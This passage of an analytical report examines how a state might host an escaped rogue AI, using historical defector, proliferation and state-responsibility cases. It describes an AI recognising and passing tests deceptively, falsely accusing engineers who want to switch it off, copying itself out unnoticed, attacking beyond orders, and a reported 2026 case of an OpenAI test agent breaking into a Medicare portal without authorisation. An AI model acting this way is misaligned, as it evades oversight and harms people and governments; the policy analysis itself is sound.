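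Other Soviet sources couldn't clear Nosenko either. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), an article in the CIA's journal, explains that the theory treated any source who vouched for him as another false defector. Golitsyn, who saw other defectors as rivals, helped write the questions and judge the answers.

The CIA's director, Richard Helms, lost patience and gave the case to the agency's Office of Security. The office took Nosenko out of solitary confinement in October 1967, questioned him again, and concluded a year later that he was a genuine defector. By then he had provided information on some 2,000 KGB officers. Angleton never accepted the office's conclusion. The House committee couldn't determine whether Nosenko was genuine, but concluded in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald at some point, for reasons it couldn't establish.

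### What the suspicion cost

The same theory held that the KGB must have spies inside the CIA to report whether the deception was working. In 1964 Golitsyn named five suspects and said there could be 30. Only one of the five, Igor Orlov, turned out to be a spy, and he had already stopped working for the CIA. An earlier suspect, Peter Karlow, had resigned under pressure even though the FBI found he was not the man Golitsyn had described. Richard Kovich's career stalled. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

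Angleton also rejected some of the agency's best sources, including Oleg Penkovskiy, who had provided valuable intelligence during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Royden reports that people who worked on Soviet operations at the time said those operations were paralysed. The damage is hard to measure. According to the CIA review's chapter on the plot's effects, Hart's team had no time to study the damage in depth, and the people they interviewed disagreed about it. Both reviews were also written inside the agency, after Angleton had lost the argument there.

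A doctor had diagnosed Golitsyn as a "paranoid personality" early in 1962, but the CIA worried mainly that he might stop cooperating, not that his theories might be wrong. He met the agency's director 11 times and got access to its personnel and operational files. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, came to suspect that Golitsyn was the real plant, but Golitsyn could do all this damage simply by being wrong. The CIA trusted him to help run its search for spies, and he did it more harm than Nosenko, the defector it had locked up.

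### Edward Snowden in Russia

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In 2013 he gave journalists thousands of the agency's secret documents. He then flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, where he was stuck in the airport for more than a month because the United States had cancelled his passport. Russia granted him asylum for a year and then a three-year residence permit, according to *Declassified US House Report Claims Snowden in Contact With Russian Intel* (2016), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He became a Russian citizen in 2022.

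Russia could benefit from Snowden's presence even if he gave it no secrets. He was an American who had exposed mass surveillance by his own government and needed Russia's protection from that government. In April 2014 he appeared by video on President Putin's annual phone-in programme and asked whether Russia spied on millions of people in the same way. Putin said it didn't. Snowden later said he had wanted to put Putin on the record, but millions of Russian viewers had watched their president reassure a famous critic of surveillance. Russia suffered relatively little for sheltering him. President Obama cancelled a planned meeting with Putin for several reasons, including Snowden's asylum.

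Snowden depended heavily on Russia. He faces American charges under the Espionage Act, and RFE/RL reported in 2016 that he wanted to return if he could get certain legal protections. He has sometimes criticised Russian policy, including a surveillance law passed that year. But anyone in his position would have to guess how much criticism the host government would accept, and could be sent home for guessing wrong.

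It is disputed whether Snowden gave Russia information. In December 2016 the House Intelligence Committee published a declassified version of its investigation, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*. Its most serious claim was that since reaching Moscow he "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services". Associated Press reporters Sullivan and Lardner noted that the next sentence was blacked out. The committee also cited a senior Russian parliamentarian who said that Snowden "did share intelligence". Snowden replied that the report made its core claims without evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden still in contact with Russian intelligence, Congressional report claims*. He has said that he took no documents to Russia and turned down an offer from the FSB.

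The public evidence doesn't settle whether Snowden gave Russia information. A fugitive under Russian protection could hardly avoid all contact with the security services, but contact doesn't prove that he told them anything. The parliamentarian might have been guessing or boasting. Even the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of Edward Snowden Disclosures*, a list of highlights from its own report, says only that American troops would be at greater risk *if* Russia or China had some of the material.

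A state hosting an AI wouldn't need it to talk in the way it needs a human defector to, because the weights would already be on the state's computers. The AI might also serve as a symbol, as Agent-4 tries to do in its letter to foreign leaders, but a government that denied having the AI couldn't display it publicly.

### Isolation or integration

The Soviet Union could isolate its German rocket engineers and still benefit because it wanted knowledge its own engineers could absorb. Once they understood the V-2, they no longer needed the people who had designed it. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be distillation. A ministry could keep the AI on a server with no outside connection, train its own model on the AI's answers, and then use that model instead.

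Isolating an AI makes it less useful to a government that wants it to attack a rival's networks. An AI on a disconnected server could write the attack software, but a person would have to check it, carry it out of the building and report back on what happened. These steps would make a hidden backdoor less likely to go unnoticed, but they would also slow the AI's work to human speed, when much of its value would come from working faster.

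A host gets more work from a guest it integrates, but it has to trust that guest. Von Braun earned that trust over the 15 years between his arrival and his NASA post, and his employers could see whether his rockets flew. He also couldn't be secretly working for Nazi Germany, which no longer existed, and by the 1950s his family and career were American. A state hosting a rogue AI may not have these assurances, because the AI might have goals that no government shares and copies in other countries. The host also couldn't wait 15 years, because rival models would overtake the AI long before then.

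Hosts can combine the two methods by giving a guest real work but keeping it away from certain decisions. Royden similarly concludes from the Golitsyn case that a defector should never see an organisation's information beyond what he reported himself. A ministry with a capable AI might well be tempted to break this rule by asking the AI to screen staff for foreign spies. The AI could then accuse the engineers who most wanted to switch it off, and officials would struggle to tell a false accusation from a good lead.

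### Vetting an AI

A host could test an AI in ways that no interrogator could have tested Nosenko. It could make a thousand copies, give each a different opportunity to betray the host, and restart them with no memory of the test. But an AI that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include British government researchers, warns that a model might also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions will have no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models. For every model, it distinguished test prompts from real use with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That doesn't show that the models behaved differently when tested, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open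 models, treats recognising a test and acting on it as separate questions. A host with the weights could build a similar detector and discount the tests that an AI seemed to recognise, but a detector that accurate would still miss many of them. The copies would also share the same weights, so if they could all recognise a test, a thousand passes would give the host little more evidence than a single pass.

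## Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network

Pakistan trusted Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who ran its uranium enrichment laboratory, so much that it hardly checked what he did. Between about 1987 and 2003, Khan and his business partners sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistani officials received warnings about him for more than a decade before they removed him from the laboratory, and he kept selling afterward.

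One of the most detailed accounts is *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. In 2009 a blog republished two of its chapters. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* covers the sales, and *end of aq network* covers what Pakistan did about them.

### The designs from the Netherlands

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. A *gas centrifuge* raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a tall tube. The heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them.

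Khan worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help. He went home with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of 100 companies that supplied the parts, according to *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004). A Dutch court convicted him of industrial espionage in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned on a technicality, according to Brown Political Review's *aq khans deals for the bomb*.

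The list of suppliers mattered because Pakistan had little industry. Khan later said the country "could not make sewing needles" when it began trying to build centrifuges. It had to buy the parts abroad, and many European firms were eager to sell. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and Khan had a network of suppliers, middlemen and front companies that could sell parts as easily as buy them.

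### How Khan escaped supervision

Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but fell out with its chairman. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, which the next ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, renamed Khan Research Laboratories in 1981, according to FINS's *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network*. Khan reported directly to the country's leader. To keep out foreign spies, Zia let few people see more than their own part of the programme. Only the president could question what Khan imported or exported, and for over 20 years nobody checked his foreign travel.

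Auditors regularly inspected the atomic energy commission's accounts, but nobody ordered an audit of Khan's laboratory until 1996. The laboratory's security staff reported to Khan. Many were army officers close to retirement, and Clary points out that they had reason to please a man who might give them their next job. New recruits to the nuclear programme had to pass checks by four agencies, while senior officials needed only the approval of their own organisation, so Khan in effect approved his own clearance.

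Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, had orders to protect the nuclear programme from foreigners but none to investigate Khan. He was breaking other countries' export laws on Pakistan's behalf, so secret flights, false paperwork and payments through Dubai were a normal part of his job. An official who noticed them couldn't easily tell whether Khan was buying for Pakistan or selling to somebody else.

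Khan also had surplus equipment to sell. In the mid-1980s his laboratory began replacing its first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the P-2, which had a stronger steel rotor and could spin twice as fast. This left him with spare P-1s, and he was ordering more parts than Pakistan needed.

### What the buyers received

Iran was the network's first known customer. In Dubai in 1987, Khan's associates offered Iranian representatives a one-page handwritten list of items for sale, including a sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran reportedly paid $3 million for some of the items. In 1994 the network began delivering parts for 500 used P-1 centrifuges, and it also supplied drawings of the P-2.

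Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that those 500 machines could have produced, in a year, only about a quarter of the uranium needed for one bomb. Iran also complained about the quality of the parts. The drawings were more useful because they let Iran skip years of research and make its own machines. One diagram from the 1987 offer showed six groups of 168 centrifuges, and Iran later built a pilot plant for six groups of 164.

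In 1990 a man claiming to represent Khan approached Iraq, which had recently fought an eight-year war against Iran. He offered enrichment technology and a bomb design for $5 million in advance, plus a 10 per cent commission on purchases. Iraqi officials suspected a trap set by Western intelligence and asked for a sample. The Gulf War began soon afterwards, and the Iraqis later told inspectors they had received nothing.

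North Korea received about 20 centrifuges in the late 1990s, along with drawings, special oils and training. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999, wrote in his memoir that the training included visits to secret centrifuge plants. Twenty machines couldn't make enough uranium for a bomb, but North Korea could copy them. In 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes to North Korea. The tubes were apparently part of an order large enough for at least 3,500 centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

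Libya was the network's biggest customer and paid at least $100 million, according to the United States. It bought 20 complete P-1 centrifuges in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 P-2s, enough to enrich uranium for about ten bombs a year. A P-2 has roughly 100 different parts, so the network needed about a million components. The network ordered them from workshops in countries such as Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey, and shipped them through Dubai. Libya never received the rotors, the hardest part to make, and inspectors later found many of the other parts in unopened boxes.

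The network also gave Libya drawings for a nuclear bomb, in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. The design was Chinese, from the 1960s, and about 95 per cent complete. Some of the papers were copies of copies, with handwritten notes that Pakistanis had taken at lectures by Chinese experts. The IISS dossier suggests that Libya lacked the trained people to complete the design, but that Iran, Iraq or North Korea could probably have done so.

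### The warnings about Khan

In 1989 the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan (no relation) that A.Q. Khan was meeting suspicious people in Dubai. The president told A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay away from the ISI. The president may have approved of the sales, or he may have thought that A.Q. Khan was buying parts for Pakistan and feared that an investigation would expose the suppliers.

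Staff at the atomic energy commission also complained about Khan, but ministers dismissed this as jealousy from a rival laboratory. In 1996 the army chief ordered the first audit of Khan's laboratory, but politicians soon dropped it. A second investigation in 1998 produced hundreds of pages on his property and bank accounts. In 2000 a third found $8 million in various accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. A former investigator said his agency wasn't politically strong enough to charge a national hero with corruption.

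Khan worked hard to be seen as a hero, and his laboratory paid at least 20 journalists. At a New York event for *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), Corera's book on the network, the host said Pakistanis revered Khan as the "father of the bomb". His popularity gave officials one reason to leave him alone. They also worried that a trial would reveal nuclear secrets and perhaps implicate some officials.

The United States had been tracking Khan since the 1970s but did little to stop him, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again*. In the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help to arm the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A 1985 law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified every year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents kept certifying this until October 1990, the year after the Soviet army left.

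Western agencies first suspected the sales to Iran in the 1990s, when Afghanistan no longer explained American inaction. By then Washington had cut off most aid and had less to threaten Pakistan with. Clary says American officials complained about Khan but rarely shared enough evidence to act on. Pakistani officials had another reason to ignore the complaints, because the United States had been trying to block Pakistan's own bomb for years.

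In 2000 Pakistan finally acted on a foreign tip and searched a plane that Khan's laboratory had chartered to North Korea. The ISI found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. Later that year he planned a secret flight with stops in Zahedan, an Iranian city known for smuggling, and refused to explain it. Musharraf removed him from the laboratory in March 2001 but gave him a ceremony and a new post as a government adviser. Khan moved his business to Dubai, and most of the dealings with Libya took place after that.

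### The ship, the confession and the pardon

Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that its centrifuges were its own work, but by 2003 inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium on them. Iran then admitted it had bought the machines second-hand. Khan secretly wrote to Iran asking it not to tell the inspectors anything new, but the ISI intercepted the letters.

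In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies, with German and Italian help, diverted the *BBC China* to the Italian port of Taranto. The German-registered ship had been sailing from Dubai to Libya. Officials removed centrifuge parts made in Malaysia but missed a Turkish shipment on board, which continued to Libya. The Libyans had been holding secret talks since March about giving up their weapons programmes. After the seizure they revealed much more, including the bomb design.

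The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Musharraf early in 2004 that Washington was about to make its evidence public. Pakistan's leaders considered putting Khan on trial, but a public trial might have exposed state secrets, and even a closed one would have angered his supporters. Pakistan also had no export control law to charge him under. The leaders chose to have him confess and ask for a pardon.

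Khan took full responsibility on television on 4 February. He said the government had never authorised the sales, although he had told investigators that three army chiefs had approved them. He spoke in English instead of Urdu, so the main audience was probably abroad. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest.

Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question Khan. It passed on written questions from the United States, the IAEA and others, and returned his answers, but had stopped by 2006. It also sent some centrifuges to the IAEA, which helped show that most of the suspicious uranium found in Iran had come from Pakistan. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession, saying he had made it under pressure. A Pakistani court ended his house arrest in 2009, and he died in 2021.

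### What the state knew

Some researchers believe that Khan was mostly acting alone. Clary called the evidence inconclusive in 2004, but concluded in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (2005) that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". The newspaper Dawn quotes him as arguing that the sales were too dangerous for Pakistan and benefited it too little, and that the money ended up in the accounts of Khan and his associates.

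One of Clary's thesis advisers was Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who had worked on nuclear policy and was not related to A.Q. Khan. Feroz Khan had inside knowledge, but also reasons to defend the army. According to an Arms Control Association review, his book *Eating Grass* portrays A.Q. Khan as a vain loose cannon who turned from buying for the army to selling for profit.

The Libyan deal fits this view best. Pakistan's government had no obvious reason to help Libya, especially after Pakistan sided with the United States in the war on terrorism in 2001, and $100 million was very little for such a risk. The offer to Iraq also looks more like business than policy, because arming both Iraq and Iran would have made no strategic sense.

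Some Pakistani generals and politicians are suspected of involvement in the nuclear transfers to Iran. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran against American influence. Two American officials say he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington stopped selling arms to Pakistan. Unnamed Pakistani officials said that in 1989 Iran's president asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto to approve a nuclear deal Beg had begun, and that she refused. Beg denies authorising any transfer.

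Beg's influence can't explain the whole relationship with Iran, because the sales began before he took command and continued after he left. According to Press Trust of India's *A Q Khan's nuke technology helps Iran* (2007), the IISS thought that Khan "probably had some signal, if not explicit permission" from his superiors, but found no clear order. The signal could have been as little as a powerful general saying that Iran deserved help.

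The case that Pakistan's government was involved is strongest for the deal with North Korea. The government was buying No-dong missiles from North Korea, and planes that belonged to the air force or were chartered through it probably carried some of the centrifuges there. In 1996 Pakistan's foreign currency reserves would have covered only three weeks of imports, so it had a reason to pay with technology. A senior North Korean defector described an exchange of missiles for enrichment technology that year. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes this as the one of the three main deals that Pakistan's government most likely knew about or approved.

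Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash for the missiles, which it could have afforded on a defence budget of about $3 billion a year. Khan also had his own reason to help North Korea. The missiles gave his laboratory a weapon to test before the rival commission had one ready, and centrifuges might have persuaded North Korea to deliver the missiles sooner. But investigators have found little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan or his partners, which is odd if he was selling for personal profit.

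*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes Pakistan's complicity as a spectrum, from Khan's authorised purchases for the country's own programme to the almost entirely private sales to Libya. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, says Khan acted as an official in some deals and as a businessman in others.

That view fits the evidence better than either extreme, but the most important witnesses all had something to protect. Khan and the generals could each look less guilty by blaming the other. Musharraf ran the investigation even though Khan had named him as one of the army chiefs who knew. Pakistan made its claim of innocence harder to believe by keeping foreign investigators away from Khan.

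### Resolution 1540

Khan's sales exposed a gap in international law. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his exports didn't violate it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce controls on exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also forbids governments from helping non-state groups obtain such weapons.

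In his testimony to Congress, *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), Fitzpatrick welcomed the resolution for making states responsible for what leaves their borders, but called its implementation feeble. The drafters hadn't set common standards for what to control because they thought agreement was politically impossible. Nobody was responsible for verifying compliance, and few countries controlled the transfer of know-how as opposed to equipment. The resolution also relies on each government to police its own exporters, which is little help if the government secretly approves of the sale.

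The courts did little to deter others. Germany sentenced one supplier to more than seven years, but a Dutch businessman who had sold to Pakistan served four months after judges threw out some of the evidence. Pakistan questioned at least 26 people but is not known to have prosecuted any of them.

Investigators also had more success recovering machines than information. The United States removed about 4,000 incomplete centrifuges from Libya, and Libya handed over its bomb drawings. But the network had reportedly put the bomb designs on computer disks in Dubai, and a Swiss engineer who worked for it admitted that he had bomb plans in his office. When the IISS published its dossier, nobody could say how many other copies existed or who had them.

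A government that took in a rogue AI could lose control of it in much the same way. Pakistan could confine Khan to his house, but it couldn't recall drawings that he and his partners had already copied. Copied weights would be even harder to contain, because anyone with enough chips could run them, whereas Libya couldn't build a bomb even with detailed drawings. Pakistan had also avoided audits and open records so that it could deny its nuclear programme, and then lacked them when it needed to know what Khan was doing. A government hiding an AI would have similar reasons to keep few records and let few people inspect the system, which would make it easier for the AI to copy itself to outside computers unnoticed.

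## When a state answers for what it shelters: the Tehran embassy case

Pakistan said Khan had acted alone, and no international court ruled on whether the state was responsible for his sales. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its officials and soldiers do in their official roles. It isn't normally responsible for what private people do unless it controls them or adopts their acts as its own, but it can break the law itself by failing to stop them. The clearest example is *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), a judgment about the American embassy in Tehran by the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states.

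### The seizure and the occupation

On 4 November 1979, militants who supported Iran's revolution overran the embassy in about three hours and took the staff hostage. They wanted the United States to hand over Iran's deposed shah. The embassy repeatedly called for help, but no police officer or soldier intervened. The United States sued Iran at the Court, and Iran refused to take part.

The judges first decided that the attack itself was not an act of the Iranian state. The militants held no official position, and there was too little evidence that any state body had told them to seize the embassy. Three days earlier Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the judges thought this too general to count as an order, and the militants claimed to have devised the plan themselves. Khomeini reportedly telephoned to congratulate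 them that evening, but the judges found that praise after the event did not make the attack an act of the state.

Iran had still broken the law by doing nothing. Two treaties, the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations, required it to protect the embassy. The Court found that the authorities knew their duty, knew that the embassy urgently needed help, had the means to provide it, and completely failed to protect it. Their response to other incidents showed that they had the means. In February 1979 Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the embassy from an earlier attack, and on 1 November police had protected it from a large crowd. When militants occupied an Iraqi consulate two days after the American embassy fell, Khomeini told them to leave.

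Iran's responsibility grew once its leaders supported the occupation. On 5 November the foreign minister said the occupation had the government's "endorsement and support". On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the shah and his property. The Court held that these decisions made the continuing occupation an act of the state and the militants its agents, so Iran was now directly responsible for what they did.

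The International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 3 that Iran owed the United States reparation, according to the Court's summary, but the ruling didn't free the hostages. Iran had already rejected the Court's December 1979 order to release them, and the Soviet Union had vetoed UN sanctions in January 1980. Iran freed the last 52 hostages in January 1981, after negotiating a deal.

### How much control makes a state responsible

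In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in 59 articles. States have never turned them into a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Article 4 covers a state's own organs, such as its army. Article 8 covers a person or group acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Judges have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires.

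The International Court of Justice set a high bar for state responsibility in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. American officials had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court ruled that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had *effective control* of the specific operations in which the abuses occurred. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists what fell short of this, including financing and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole. The United States still lost, because arming and training the contras was itself an unlawful use of force.

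In 1999 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, *overall control*, to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The question arose in the case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. A state had overall control of an armed group if it supported the group and also helped to organise or plan its military activity, even if it didn't direct each operation. The test applied only to organised groups. The International Court of Justice rejected it for questions of state responsibility in 2007, so a government accused of using an AI as a proxy could expect that court to require effective control.

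### Adoption and the duty to prevent harm

Article 11 builds on the Tehran judgment. If a state acknowledges and adopts otherwise private conduct as its own, the article makes the state responsible for that conduct, but only to the extent that the state adopts it. According to the commission's commentary, verbal approval is not normally enough. Khomeini had gone further by deciding to prolong the occupation and using the hostages to make demands.

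A state's duty to prevent harm goes back to the older Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It concluded in 1949 that nobody could have laid them without Albania knowing, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this a duty of *due diligence*, which means that a state has to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm but doesn't have to succeed.

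In Corfu Channel, the Court also addressed how to prove that a state knew what was happening on its territory, a problem that would come up with a hidden AI. It held that control of the territory alone doesn't prove knowledge. But because that control keeps the victim from collecting direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does, while the United States and Israel have doubted it. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. An AI would probably do much of its damage over networks, so a state sheltering one could argue that it had only ignored a voluntary norm.

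### Applying the rules to a host state

Suppose again that an escaped model is renting servers in a commercial data centre outside the capital. A government that *tolerates* the model isn't responsible for its acts as if they were the government's own. But the government may breach its duty of due diligence if it knows the model is attacking other countries and could have the servers switched off. If the model only does paid translation, foreign governments have little to complain about. A host that had recently shut down another rogue AI would struggle to claim it couldn't stop this one, just as Iran's earlier rescue of the embassy counted against it.

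Sheltering a rogue AI model makes a government's own conduct worse, but it does not necessarily make the model's attacks acts of the state. Chips and electricity from an army data centre resemble the weapons and money that the United States gave the contras. If the model still chooses its own targets, the host lacks effective control, but the host's help could be unlawful in itself.

The Court has said that a group can count as part of a state if it depends on that state completely and is merely its instrument. An AI with all its copies in one army building would depend on the state completely, but it would not be a mere instrument if it pursued its own goals. A victim therefore couldn't meet this test just by showing that the model can't run without its host.

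*Adoption* ties the model's acts most closely to the state. If the country's cyber command uses the model against a rival's power grid, the attack is the act of a state organ under Article 4. If the model attacks the grid by itself and the government then claims the attack as its own, Article 11 makes the government responsible for that attack, but not for a bank robbery the model also committed.

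A government that denies having the model has not acknowledged the model's conduct as its own, so Article 11 doesn't apply. Its accusers would have to prove that it gave instructions, and most of the evidence would be inside its buildings. Hosts therefore have a legal reason to keep quiet, in addition to their political ones.

### Whether the rules fit an AI

Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and an AI is legally neither. Article 11 refers only to "conduct", which is easier to apply to software. Recent scholarship avoids the problem by treating the AI as something the state uses. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that lawyers turn to Article 8 too often. When a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system, Article 4 makes the state responsible regardless of who or what carried out the action.

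*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals more than that of states. A commander who approved a system weeks earlier might honestly say he had no idea what it would attack. The paper also notes that treaty law requires states to review new weapons for legality, and that none has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

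These arguments are strong for a system that an army chose and deployed, but a rogue AI has goals of its own. Suppose the cyber command asks the AI it shelters to attack a power grid, and the AI also attacks several hospitals. If the AI is the command's weapon, the state is responsible for the attacks on the hospitals too, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. If the AI is an independent actor that agreed to do a job, the state may be responsible only for the attack on the grid and for failing to protect the hospitals.

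The host would prefer the second description, and clear evidence that the AI had disobeyed would make it more believable. The first is still the better rule once an army has put the AI to work, because otherwise a government would face less liability for an AI it couldn't control than for one it could. If officials have only left the AI alone, or supplied it with electricity and chips, there may be no state act to describe, and the victim's case would rest on what the government itself did or failed to do.

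### The Australian Medicare incident

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia had to decide whom to blame. OpenAI was testing an internal model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from emails released to the Australian parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

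The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the public page, without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The news took three months to reach the prime minister:

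- *By 12 August*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing old test runs.
- *On 10 September*, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- *On 11 September*, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- *On 15 September*, they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
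- *On 19 September*, the prime minister's office found out.

The agency wasn't eager for publicity either. On 18 September its head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to announce the breach without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

Australia took its complaint to OpenAI. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and objected to the delay. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) cites a BBC report that he also spoke of "legal consequences". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in October.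 According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had contacted technical people because they treated the breach as a technical matter.

It is unclear whether anyone broke Australian law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent didn't, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and quotes the deputy prime minister saying the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in, which makes the legal question harder to settle.

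The Australian government now wants clearer duties for AI companies. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). They include considering a deadline for compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The offence would resemble due diligence between states, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions instead of the AI's intentions.

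Press coverage of the incident mentions no Australian claim against the United States, and such a claim would have been weak. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that American officials ordered the break-in or adopted it afterwards. OpenAI doesn't seem to have noticed until August, so Washington could hardly have known in June. In the opinion article *US v China*, Alpert took the incident as a sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts that no government had decided on. Australia would have a better case if it warned Washington about a particular agent, American officials did nothing, and the agent attacked again.

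Australia could trace the agent because its developer came forward. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. A government secretly hosting a rogue AI would have little reason to disclose such a breach.

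## Bin Laden in Afghanistan: demands, sanctions and war

The judgment against Iran didn't free the hostages in Tehran. A government that wants another state to give somebody up usually has to offer it something or threaten it. Between 1996 and 2001 the United States tried both with the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and was sheltering Osama bin Laden, the leader of the terrorist group al-Qaeda. The Taliban refused, and the United States went to war after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the same period, Libya and Syria gave way to pressure over people they were protecting.

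### Bin Laden's expulsion from Sudan

Bin Laden came from a rich Saudi family and lived in Sudan from 1991. He owned several businesses there, but the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the attacks, found that most were small or unprofitable. Sudan also sheltered militants from many other countries. In June 1995 some of them tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. When Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on it in April 1996.

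By then Sudanese officials were asking foreign governments what would ease the pressure. According to the 9/11 Commission, they offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis pardoned him, but the Saudis had revoked his citizenship and didn't want him back. The United States hadn't yet charged him with a crime, so its ambassador pushed only for his expulsion. A Sudanese minister later claimed that Sudan had offered him to the Americans, but the commission found no credible evidence of this. Bin Laden flew to Afghanistan on 19 May 1996.

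The expulsion from Sudan hurt bin Laden at first. Sudan seized his property, and some of his followers left him. But it also sent him to Afghanistan, where foreign governments had very little influence, and within two years al-Qaeda was stronger than before.

### What the Taliban gained from bin Laden

Bin Laden landed in Jalalabad, then run by a council of local Islamic leaders. The Taliban captured Jalalabad and the capital, Kabul, that September. Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, was the Taliban's main patron. Its officers reportedly introduced bin Laden to Taliban leaders because they hoped his camps would train fighters for Kashmir.

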